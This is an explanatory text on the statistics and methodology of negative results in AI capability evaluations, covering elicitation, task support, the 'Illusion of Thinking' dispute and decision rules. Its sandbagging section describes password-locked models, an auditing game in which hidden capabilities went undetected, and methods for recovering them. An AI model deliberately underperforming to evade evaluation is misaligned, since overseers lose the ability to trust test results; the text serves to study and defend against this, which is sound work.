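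Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training puts into the model. Before the model learns from each example, it predicts the correct answer, and a poor prediction costs more bits than a good one. The researchers add up these costs over all n examples and subtract what n fresh examples would cost the finished model:

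Excess description length = (total cost during training) − n × (finished model's average cost)

Suppose the training uses 100 yes-or-no questions. The model starts by guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit per question, and ends at 0.05 bits. If the loss drops to 0.05 after three questions, the excess is 3 × 0.95, or 2.85 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 100, the excess is about 47.5 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but the model in the first case needed far less information, as you'd expect if it already had the skill. A low excess isn't conclusive, because Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can sometimes remove a lot of uncertainty about which rule applies.

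Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in attempts that earned a reward. Some think it can only reveal capabilities the model already has, because a model that never finds a correct solution earns no reward to learn from. Wang and colleagues think it can create new ones. They trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, and the models could then solve problems with several operations that they could not solve before. The models could already do the single steps but could not chain them reliably. If the claim is about how often the model solves the whole problem, it makes sense to say that training created the capability.

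### Models that hide a known capability

Researchers don't know how much of an ordinary model's ability elicitation has missed. They therefore build models with a hidden capability whose size they have measured, to serve as a positive control for elicitation.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced *password-locked* models for this purpose in 2024. Such a model performs well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. The researchers measured its ability with the password, then tried to recover that ability without it. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training recovered less when the demonstrations were often wrong, no matter how many were used.

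In the UK AI Security Institute's study, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two with hidden capabilities and three without, and a blue team of the same size tried to identify which were which. The blue team had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with permission. In the first round it classified one of the five models correctly, and the only model it was confident in deploying was one of the two with hidden capabilities. In the second round it classified two correctly.

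Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of a task raised both locked models' scores to at least the level they reached with the password, but the demonstration had to come from the same task. The blue team trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the security puzzles, and classified it as harmless. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a security puzzle, so Taylor and colleagues found the 35-point gain from that training only after the game. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't improve any of them, although it had worked in earlier studies.

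Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Both of their locked models also came from the same Llama model.

More recent work has recovered hidden capabilities without training. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for the layer at which a model's tendency to answer badly takes effect, then overwrote one component of the model's internal state there without changing its parameters. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% of the hidden performance. With a fourth kind of lock, it failed at every layer, and they needed a different intervention.

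Tan and colleagues had to compare the model's honest and underperforming states, which for some locks meant using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects to such tests because an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Tan and colleagues' experiment is very good evidence that the capability was there, but weaker evidence that an auditor could have found it.

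Success with one elicitation method is also little evidence that another will work. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), training on demonstrations fully recovered a hidden programming ability that reinforcement learning had failed to recover. The choice of test model matters too. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers learn little about an elicitation method from a model whose capability is too easy to elicit or has actually been lost.

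### What deliberate underperformance does to a failure

Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. A dishonest developer could train a model to do it, or it could arise by accident during training.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable S would hold back on every task. If S can complete 30% of the tasks in F, the probability of 20 straight failures is about 0.1 instead of 0.0008. The failures still favour the rival hypothesis of a 1% success rate, but by a factor of about 8 instead of a thousand. Adding more tasks can't bring the probability below 0.1, because an S that was holding back would fail those too, and checking the grader doesn't help either.

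Elicitation does help. Suppose that training on demonstrations would restore S's performance in 95% of the cases where it was holding back. If S still fails all 20 tasks after this training, the factor rises back to about 140. These percentages are invented. A real study would have to estimate the 95% from models with known hidden capabilities, and those capabilities may be easier to elicit than any S is hiding.

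The possibility of sandbagging weakens only the evidence from failures, because a model can't pass a test by holding back. Taylor and colleagues thought it likely that the models of late 2025 could not sandbag undetectably without special training, but they gave no strong assurance of this. They recommend that developers train models on examples of the tested task, which can remove underperformance whether or not it is deliberate.

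### What a study should report

Readers can judge a negative result only if they know what the researchers tried. The target already records the tools, the surrounding software and the permitted budget. For S, the report should add:

- **Instructions:** the prompts and worked examples, and whether the researchers chose among them on tasks other than the 20 they scored.
- **Selection:** who or what chose the final answer, if S had more than one attempt.
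- **Budget used:** how much of the permitted time, money and reasoning S spent.
- **Training:** the method, the source of the demonstrations, and how much a comparison model gained from the same training.
- **People:** their expertise, the hours they spent, and whether they had access to the model's parameters.
- **Check:** how much of a known hidden capability the same effort recovered in another model.

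The report should also say whether S was still improving when the researchers stopped. If its score on practice tasks had risen from 0% to 4% to 9% over the last three weeks, a fourth week might well have changed the result.

Suppose two engineers spent 80 hours on prompts and tools and trained S on ten demonstrations from F, but S never succeeded. They can conclude that S fails these tasks after that effort. To conclude that S can't do them, they would need a reason to think that a larger or different effort would add little. The blue team had no such reason when it classified Oak as harmless.

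How much effort is enough depends on whose use of S the claim covers. If people can reach S only through its developer's website and can't retrain it, a thorough search over prompts, tools and repeated attempts may cover most of what they could try. If the parameters are public, anyone with suitable hardware can train S further, so a study that didn't try training leaves out one of the most effective methods.

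## Support: whether the study contains cases that could show the capability

S can show a capability only on the tasks researchers give it, however well they elicit that capability. If those tasks could not have revealed the capability, S's failure on them is not evidence that S lacks it.

### Overlap in causal inference

People who estimate the effect of a treatment from existing records face the same difficulty. Suppose a hospital gave a new drug to every patient over 70 and half of its younger patients. The records can show what the drug did for the younger patients, but not for those over 70, because there are no untreated patients of that age to compare them with. Ten more years of records under the same policy wouldn't help.

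Researchers in causal inference call the missing condition *overlap*, or support. Li (2025), in *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support*, states it for the effect of a treatment on the people who received it. For every set of recorded characteristics x found among those people, there must be some chance that a person with the same characteristics is untreated. In symbols, this is P(W = 0 | X = x) > 0, where W is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, and X is a person's recorded characteristics.

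Li applies the condition to a well-known dataset on a job-training programme, which combines trainees from an experiment with untrained people from a survey. Sorting everyone by age and education gives 72 cells. Both groups appear in 37 cells, only untrained people in 27, only trainees in one, and nobody in the other seven. If the question is how training affected the trainees, the 27 cells are not a problem, but the cell with only trainees is, because it has no untrained people to compare them with. The groups appear to overlap much less once Li also accounts for race, marital status and earlier earnings. Li warns that standard methods return an estimate whether or not a valid comparison exists. A score of 0 out of 20 can mislead in the same way, because it looks just as precise when half the tasks were impossible.

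A capability test has *support* for a verdict on a kind of task if it includes runs in which S could exercise the capability and doing so would change the result. On that kind of task, a recorded success must be clearly more likely if the claim is true (probability q₁) than if it is false (probability q₀).

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) show how much it matters whether a study's cases could reveal what it is testing for. They planted faults in parts of a simulated decision-making system and checked whether its overall behaviour revealed them. How much of a part's normal activity passed through the fault predicted detection better than how much of the part they had altered. The test detected the faults in none of 54 cases when they affected about 15% of the activity, and in all 54 when they affected about 95%.

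### Four ways a study can lack support

The study of S lost most of its support because 12 of its 20 runs crashed before S had done anything, leaving only eight in which S could act. If S just meets the 30% standard, it fails all eight with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.058. Many researchers reject a claim when the result would have had less than a 5% chance if the claim were true. By that rule, eight failures are too few to reject the claim about S, though 20 valid failures would have been enough. Eight failures are also only about 16 times as likely with a success rate of 1% as with one of 30%, whereas 20 valid failures would have been about a thousand times as likely.

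A study can also include tasks that nobody can solve. How much these weaken the study depends on what it is meant to establish. If a quarter of the tasks in F are impossible, a claim that S completes 30% of F can still be tested, and S has to complete 40% of the remaining tasks for it to be true. A claim that S completes 80% of F would be false for any system, so testing S would add nothing. But if researchers want to know how well S reasons, its failures on the impossible tasks are not evidence either way.

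Even possible tasks can be too hard to distinguish a system that meets the claim from one that doesn't. Suppose 30% of the tasks in F are short repairs, which S always completes, and the rest are long ones, which it never completes, so S meets the standard. A random draw of 20 tasks would almost certainly include some short repairs, so the figure of 0.0008 still holds. If the researchers instead choose the 20 hardest tasks, S will fail all of them even though the claim is true. Tasks can also be too easy for a comparison. If S completes every task with or without its planning module, the researchers will find no difference, even if the module is very useful on harder tasks.

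*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) gives an example of a test that was too hard. Lam-Muir trained a small model to answer questions by following a chain of relations in an invented world. The model needed 13,055 epochs (rounds of training) to master three-step questions. During that training it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step questions right, and at the end it got none. It then mastered four-step questions in another eight epochs. The score of zero accurately reflected what the model could do at the time, but a model thousands of epochs from success could have scored the same.

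The tested tasks may differ from the tasks the claim is about. Kaur rightly lists testing the right kind of task as a separate requirement from having enough data, because adding more tasks of the wrong kind doesn't fix the mismatch.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a negative result that newspapers reported widely and critics attacked for its lack of support. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

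- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping along a line with one gap.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
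- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models had no tools, so they could not write and run code. Each could produce up to 64,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size. A program checked the list of moves, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to zero at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to show less of their working, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning and that their reasoning had a fundamental limit.

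The most damaging objection in Lawsen's (2025) reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, concerned the River Crossing puzzle. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the Apple group had tested six or more pairs with that boat and scored every attempt as a failure. A model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

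Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi scores reflected the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution no longer fits within 64,000 tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99.33% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
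| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically none |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | The list does not fit |

An earlier draft put the limit at about seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that models don't do that. The correction weakens the argument considerably, because the models had failed by nine disks, where the list needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen then suggested that the models were *choosing* to stop early, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

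Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a strong statistical result. This is good evidence that the models had learned the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out move by move. Programs for this famous puzzle are also probably common in their training data.

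In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They defended the rest. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves needed for eight disks. A model that simply stops writing doesn't make an illegal move, so this is quite a good answer to Lawsen's suggestion. Most models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

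The paper also considers whether long lists fail because models choose each token partly at random. Without this randomness, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks, whereas with it the model had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

Slips also have sources other than randomness. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves fits a reliability of 99.33% per move, as in the table. The same reliability would give a success rate of only 3% at nine disks, so 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. A sudden fall to zero is therefore compatible with a small, steady error rate, and needn't mean that the model's reasoning broke down at nine disks. The real error rate probably isn't constant, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Slips in execution would still explain why giving the models a method they already knew didn't help, but not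 why they failed on an 11-move river crossing.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Apple group had not tested. To keep answer length from affecting the result, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the resulting position before each new request. It still struggled at around eight disks. Splitting the puzzle may have made it harder in one respect, because the model had to work out its plan again from each new position. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often repeating legal moves without making progress.

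On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, with 10 attempts at each, and got very different results. Gemini had little trouble with a two-seat boat, even on the three-pair puzzle that most of the Apple group's models had failed to solve. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It struggled only with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat.

The evidence supports only a narrow part of the original conclusion. Several reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably write out the solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with about eight disks or more, even though their output limits left ample room for it. That matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out a long procedure exactly and unaided. The River Crossing failures with six or more pairs are not evidence about the models. The failures with three pairs are evidence against the models that failed,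 but Gemini succeeded, so those failures don't reflect a limit on reasoning models in general.

The puzzles gave too little support to the claim about general problem-solving. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning tasks, and failure on the puzzles is evidence of failure on other tasks only if something connects those tasks to the puzzles.

### Why failure on one kind of task sets no limit on another

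Gemini struggled to get five pairs across a river but managed 100, because the larger puzzle came with a bigger boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but little planning. With five pairs and three seats, most moves lead to a dead end or a broken rule.

Let A be the tasks in the study and B the tasks the claim is about, with no task in both. Imagine a program that checks whether a task belongs to A, gives up if it does, and otherwise solves it. It fails every test in the study and succeeds at everything in B. A program that solves nothing would produce the same test results, so researchers can't tell from the results which program they have, however many tasks they take from A.

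Password-locked models are real systems that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A study that used only prompts without the password could include a million tasks and still set no limit on how well the model performs with it.

Researchers therefore need a linking assumption, and one kind concerns how much the tested mix of tasks overlaps with the claim's mix. S's success rates on the two mixes can differ by at most their *total variation distance*, which is the share of one mix that would have to change to turn it into the other. Suppose S's true success rate on the tested mix is 0% and the claim's mix differs from it by 20%. S can then complete at most 20% of the claim's tasks, which refutes the 30% claim. If the mixes differ by 40%, S could complete up to 40% of the claim's tasks, so the result does not refute the claim.

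The abilities can also be linked because one depends on the other. If every task in B contains a task from A as a necessary step, and S can't do that step in any form, S can't complete the tasks in B. Researchers have to check whether the step is necessary. For example, a model that can't write out all 32,767 moves itself can still solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a program, if it is allowed to.

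### What a finite test can certify about a whole family

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out mathematically when a limited number of tests can establish something about a whole family of tasks. Their positive result concerns average performance in several environments at once.

Suppose one customer's work is 80% short repairs and 20% long ones, and another customer's is the reverse. A developer can estimate how often S will succeed for each of them from one study, by testing S on an equal mix of short and long repairs and reweighting the results. For the first customer, each short repair counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each long one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If S completes 40% of the short repairs and 10% of the long ones, its estimated success rate for this customer is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%.

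This is efficient only if the test mix q includes enough of what each environment contains. For an environment with task mix p, Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch as

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

where the sum runs over the kinds of task z. They choose q to make the worst mismatch across the environments as small as possible, and call the result V. To estimate all m success rates to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any of the estimates is further off, the number of runs needed is at most proportional to

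(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

The positive result therefore depends on a single test mix covering every environment reasonably well. If the environments have nothing in common, the developer can do little better than test each one separately, and the number of runs grows in proportion to m.

In the example V is 0.36, so covering both customers costs little extra. If only 1% of the test tasks were long repairs, the mismatch for the second customer would be about 63, and the bound on the number of runs would be nearly 50 times higher. A sample of 20 tasks from that mix would contain no long repairs at all about 82% of the time. If the test had no long repairs, the formula would divide by zero, and no number of runs would be enough. This is the overlap condition again. (Wu and colleagues also prove that a large V makes testing expensive for a broad class of methods, but they leave open whether some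 other method could avoid the cost.)

Wu and colleagues' impossibility result is about rules that a system must follow on *every* input, such as always adding correctly. Suppose the inputs are the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, and a tester wants to estimate, to within M, how many of them the system gets wrong. The tester may choose each question based on earlier answers but can't look inside the system. They show that no method with T questions can make this estimate reliably for every system if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2ⁿ.

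The proof compares a perfect system with one that fails on a hidden block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. A tester who asks that few questions misses the block at least three-quarters of the time and then gets identical answers from both systems. With 40 binary digits, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and even 137 million questions would not let a tester reliably count the errors to within 1,000. A very small circuit can contain such a block, so the result doesn't depend on strange or enormous systems.

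The same proof applies to negative results, with successes and failures swapped. From any feasible number of failures, we cannot tell a system that never succeeds from one that succeeds on a hidden block of 2,001 inputs. This makes it very hard to refute the claim that S succeeds *somewhere* in a large family. We can still refute the claim that S completes 30% of the family, because 2,001 inputs out of a trillion are a negligible share, and random sampling would reveal a rate anywhere near 30%.

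The impossibility also disappears if researchers know enough about the system. Wu and colleagues give the example of a system that must report whether a certain set of digits in its input contains an odd number of ones. If the researchers know that it computes this for *some* set, using the wrong set makes it wrong on exactly half of all inputs. Ten random inputs will expose the mistake with a probability of more than 99.9%. Knowing the form of the system lets the researchers draw conclusions about inputs they didn't test from the ones they did, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model.

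### Verdicts of "not evaluable"

When support is missing, researchers can decline to give a score. Zhu and Chang built this into their simulator study. They had 72 units to evaluate (24 parts of the system, each under three levels of demand) and collected 15 batches of data for each unit. They scored a unit only if at least 14 of its 15 batches contained enough observations with the suspected fault and enough without it. Each of those batches had to meet both conditions, because if 14 batches met each condition separately, only 13 might meet both.

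Of the 72 units, 17 failed an initial check on the fault-free data and another failed the paired check. Only the remaining 54 could receive the result "not detected". The other 18 had no result, and Zhu and Chang report that number alongside the scores. Their study comes from a company and covers a single simulator. They don't offer the threshold of 14 batches as a general standard.

Lam-Muir reached a similar conclusion before collecting any data. The plan was to track whether information about the right answer built up inside the model before the model could give that answer. The study would include only questions the model still got wrong, so questions would drop out as the model improved. A rising or falling curve might then have come from changes in the set of questions rather than in the model.

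Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that stayed eligible over several stages of training, with at least two questions for each of the 40 possible answers. It found none, even across two neighbouring stages. The largest set had 84 questions, more than the minimum of 80, but they covered too few of the answers. Lam-Muir therefore recorded the question of whether information built up as "not cleanly evaluable", which it distinguishes from finding that none did.

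People with a stake in the outcome can abuse the verdict "not evaluable". A developer whose model has failed an important test has a strong incentive to argue that the tasks were unrepresentative or the conditions unfair, because that verdict sounds much better than "failed".

The best protection is to set the conditions for support before anyone sees the results, as Zhu and Chang did. Before learning how a related experiment turned out, Lam-Muir had also declared that the curve could not be estimated and had ruled out five ways of rescuing it, such as smoothing the curve or relaxing the requirement. Researchers should also apply the conditions to successes. If the developer of S wants to exclude eight tasks as unfair, it should have to exclude them even if S passed three of them.

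If a requirement is so strict that no study could meet it, no study could refute the claim. Researchers can check for this by applying the requirement to a case that should meet it. Lam-Muir used a positive control in an earlier analysis, which also reached no verdict, to confirm that the procedure could return a result when its conditions were met.

If the 12 lost runs don't count against S, no one, including its developer, can cite them as proof that S is too weak to be dangerous. A developer who needs an answer, either to sell S or to show that it is safe, still has to repair the server and rerun the 12 tasks.

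## The decision rule: how much failure counts as refutation

Suppose the developer repairs the tool server and reruns the 12 lost tasks, and S fails those too. The researchers now have 20 valid failures. To decide whether these refute the claim that S completes at least 30% of the tasks in F, they need a rule for how unlikely a result would have to be if the claim were true.

### Testing a success rate against a threshold

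The usual rule is a *one-sided test*. The researchers assume that the claim is only just true, with S completing exactly 30% of the tasks, and calculate the chance of a result at least as bad as the one they got. This chance is the *p-value*. If it is 5% or less, they reject the claim. (The 5% is a convention, called the significance level.) With 20 tasks, the chance of k or fewer successes is

Σ C(20, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(20 − i)

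where the sum runs from i = 0 to k, and C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of 20. This gives 3.5% for two successes and 10.7% for three, so S could complete two of the tasks and the result would still refute the claim.

To uphold the claim, the researchers need the opposite test. They assume that S completes no more than 30% of the tasks and ask how likely it would be to do as well as it did. Ten or more successes would have a chance of 4.8%. The full rule is:

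| Successes in 20 valid runs | Verdict on "at least 30%" |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | Refuted |
| 3 to 9 | Undecided |
| 10 to 20 | Upheld |

The undecided band is wide because 20 runs are few. If a system really completes 5% of the tasks, the verdict on the claim would be "refuted" 92% of the time, but if it completes 20%, which is also short of the claim, the verdict would be "refuted" only 21% of the time. Statisticians call this chance of detecting that a claim is false the *power* of the test.

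With eight runs, the power is zero, because refuting the claim would have taken nine valid failures.

In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the same test to dangerous capabilities. An evaluator sets a safety threshold, runs n independent trials, counts the successes and asks whether the true success rate is below the threshold. Applying the test to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

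### The upper bound after nothing but failures

A test of the 30% claim gives a verdict on that claim only. It is often more useful to know the highest success rate that the failures leave open. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If researchers always use a 95% upper bound on the success rate, the true rate will exceed their bound in at most 5% of studies. For 20 failures in 20 attempts, the bound is 13.9%.

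When n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n. Kaur credits this shortcut, the *rule of three*, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate is probably below 1%. For 20 failures the shortcut gives 15%, which is slightly too high.

If the grader records only 40% of successes, the 13.9% is a bound on *recorded* successes, and the bound on real ones is 13.9% / 0.4, or 34.8%. The three versions of the study of S therefore lead to different verdicts:

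| Study in which S never succeeds | 95% upper bound | Claim of at least 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 valid runs, sound grader | 13.9% | Refuted |
| 8 valid runs, sound grader | 31.2% | Undecided |
| 20 valid runs, grader records 40% of successes | 34.8% | Undecided |

With the poor grader, the researchers would need 24 failures, since 0.88²⁴ is 4.7% and 0.88²³ is 5.3%. (This assumes that the grader misses each success independently.)

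Even if the grader is sound, S may complete one task in ten. The researchers can say that S completes fewer than 14% of the tasks in F under the stated conditions, but they don't have enough evidence to say that S can't do these tasks.

### Rare successes and related trials

The same formula requires very large studies when even rare successes would matter. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of wrongly clearing a system below 5% takes 299 trials if the system produces the harmful output 1% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05), and 2,995 trials if it does so 0.1% of the time. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for the first rate. But a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time would still have a 59% chance of producing none across all 520 prompts.

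These figures assume that the trials are independent. If many of the prompts are rewordings of one another, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest, so the later refusals add little. The standard correction divides the number of trials by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

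Suppose the 20 tasks for S come from four software projects, with five tasks from each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and the 20 runs count as about 14 independent runs. The upper bound rises to about 19%, so the failures still refute the 30% claim. If ρ is 1, the 20 runs count as only four, and the bound is 53%, too high to refute the claim. Kaur warns that putting the corrected number of runs into the formula is only a rough method and prefers to model the dependence itself, for example with a beta-binomial. Under that model, the failures no longer refute the claim once ρ exceeds about 0.5.

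Researchers also have to keep track of what they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful *responses*, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

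### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

A 5% level doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly concluding that S can't repair billing software might lose a firm some money, but the same mistake about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack could do much more damage.

Kaur derives a threshold from these costs. Let O₀ be the odds that the claim is true before the study, and let L be the cost of wrongly rejecting a true claim divided by the cost of wrongly keeping a false one. Rejecting the claim is the better choice when the odds after the study are no more than 1/L. Those odds are O₀ multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio has to fall to

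τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

or lower. For S, with a 1% success rate as the rival hypothesis, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71:

| Chance beforehand that S is capable | Relative cost L | Threshold τ | Failures in a row needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 27 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 | 7 |

In the last row, seven failures are enough to act on even though they would not refute the claim at the 5% level. The people deciding already doubted that S was capable, so they needed less evidence. Someone who began at 50% would not accept that verdict, so researchers who use this rule should publish both O₀ and L. A developer that wants to clear its own model has a reason to start with a low O₀.

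Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks it equally likely that a model does harm at the suspected rate or at half that rate. This regulator would need at least 915 trials without harm to reject a harm rate of 1%, and at least 9,204 to reject a rate of 0.1%. These figures are higher than 299 and 2,995 partly because it is hard to distinguish a model that does harm at the suspected rate from one that does harm half as often.

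### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Twenty eight-hour runs are expensive, so researchers might like to stop early if S keeps failing. They can do this with a *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose they want to distinguish a 30% success rate from 5%. They start with a likelihood ratio of 1, multiply it by 0.7/0.95 (about 0.74) after each failure and by 0.3/0.05 (which is 6) after each success, and stop under these conditions:

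- if the ratio falls to 1/20 or lower, the claim is refuted;
- if it reaches 20 or higher, the claim is upheld against the 5% rival;
- if neither has happened after 40 runs, the claim is undecided.

An S that fails every task would reach the first condition after ten runs, half of the original 20. If it succeeded once along the way, it would take 17 runs. The researchers can check after every run without losing control of the error rate, because if S completes at least 30% of the tasks, the chance that the ratio *ever* falls to 1/20 is at most 5%. *Supermartingales for one-sided tests* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for the t-test, a standard test of an average. The rule does not work well for rates between the two hypotheses. A system that completes 15% of the tasks could end up with any of the three verdicts.

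Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a test of this type needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

An ordinary test checked repeatedly does not have this protection. If the researchers calculate the one-sided p-value after every run and stop as soon as it is 5% or less, they will stop after nine runs with no successes, 14 with one, or 19 with two. An S that completes exactly 30% of the tasks would meet one of these conditions within 20 runs about 8% of the time. If the researchers kept going without limit, they would be certain to wrongly refute the claim eventually.

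Some corrections for repeated checking tighten the threshold at each check but still reject correct models too often. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) tests whether a physical model fits its data as more of the data arrive. One of its comparison rules requires a p-value below 0.05 at the first check, 0.05/2 at the second, 0.05/3 at the third, and so on. These levels add up to more than 0.05 by the second check, and the rule rejected a correct model in 8.5% of simulations. A method with a guarantee like the likelihood-ratio rule's above rejected it in one of 200 simulations.

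### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Uplift claims compare two groups, and researchers often report a negative result as "no significant difference". This means only that the data are reasonably compatible with no difference, and they may be just as compatible with a large one.

Suppose someone claims that S raises the share of engineers who finish a repair by at least 10 percentage points. Researchers could get any of these results:

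| Engineers per group | Finished with S | Finished without S | 90% interval for the difference | Significant? | Claim of at least 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 55% | 50% | −13 to +23 points | No | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 55% | 50% | +1 to +9 points | Yes | Refuted |
| 1,000 | 65% | 50% | +11 to +19 points | Yes | Upheld |

The first study found no significant difference, but the true gain could easily be 20 points. The second found a significant difference but still refutes the claim, because it shows that the gain is smaller than 10 points. To refute an uplift claim, researchers therefore have to name the smallest effect that matters and get a result that rules out an effect that large.

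Showing that two groups perform about equally requires an *equivalence test*, usually done as two one-sided tests. With a margin of 10 points, one test must reject the hypothesis that S helps by 10 points or more, and the other must reject the hypothesis that S hurts by 10 points or more. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, bases its verdicts on this procedure and returns "inconclusive" when the interval contains the threshold.

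Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests for studies of whether AI helps people do harm. They advise researchers to plan around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, for example a fivefold improvement in performance, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They reason that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm.

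Comparing two systems takes far more data than bounding the harm rate of one. By Kaur's figures, 299 trials without harm are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate. Detecting that a new model has half the harm rate of an old model with a 1% rate takes about 3,679 prompts per model, for only 80% power.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory beginners

An organiser of the largest public trial of AI help in biology, writing for METR (2026), recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The organisers had good reason to run the trial, because such a score doesn't show whether the model would help a beginner get further in a real laboratory.

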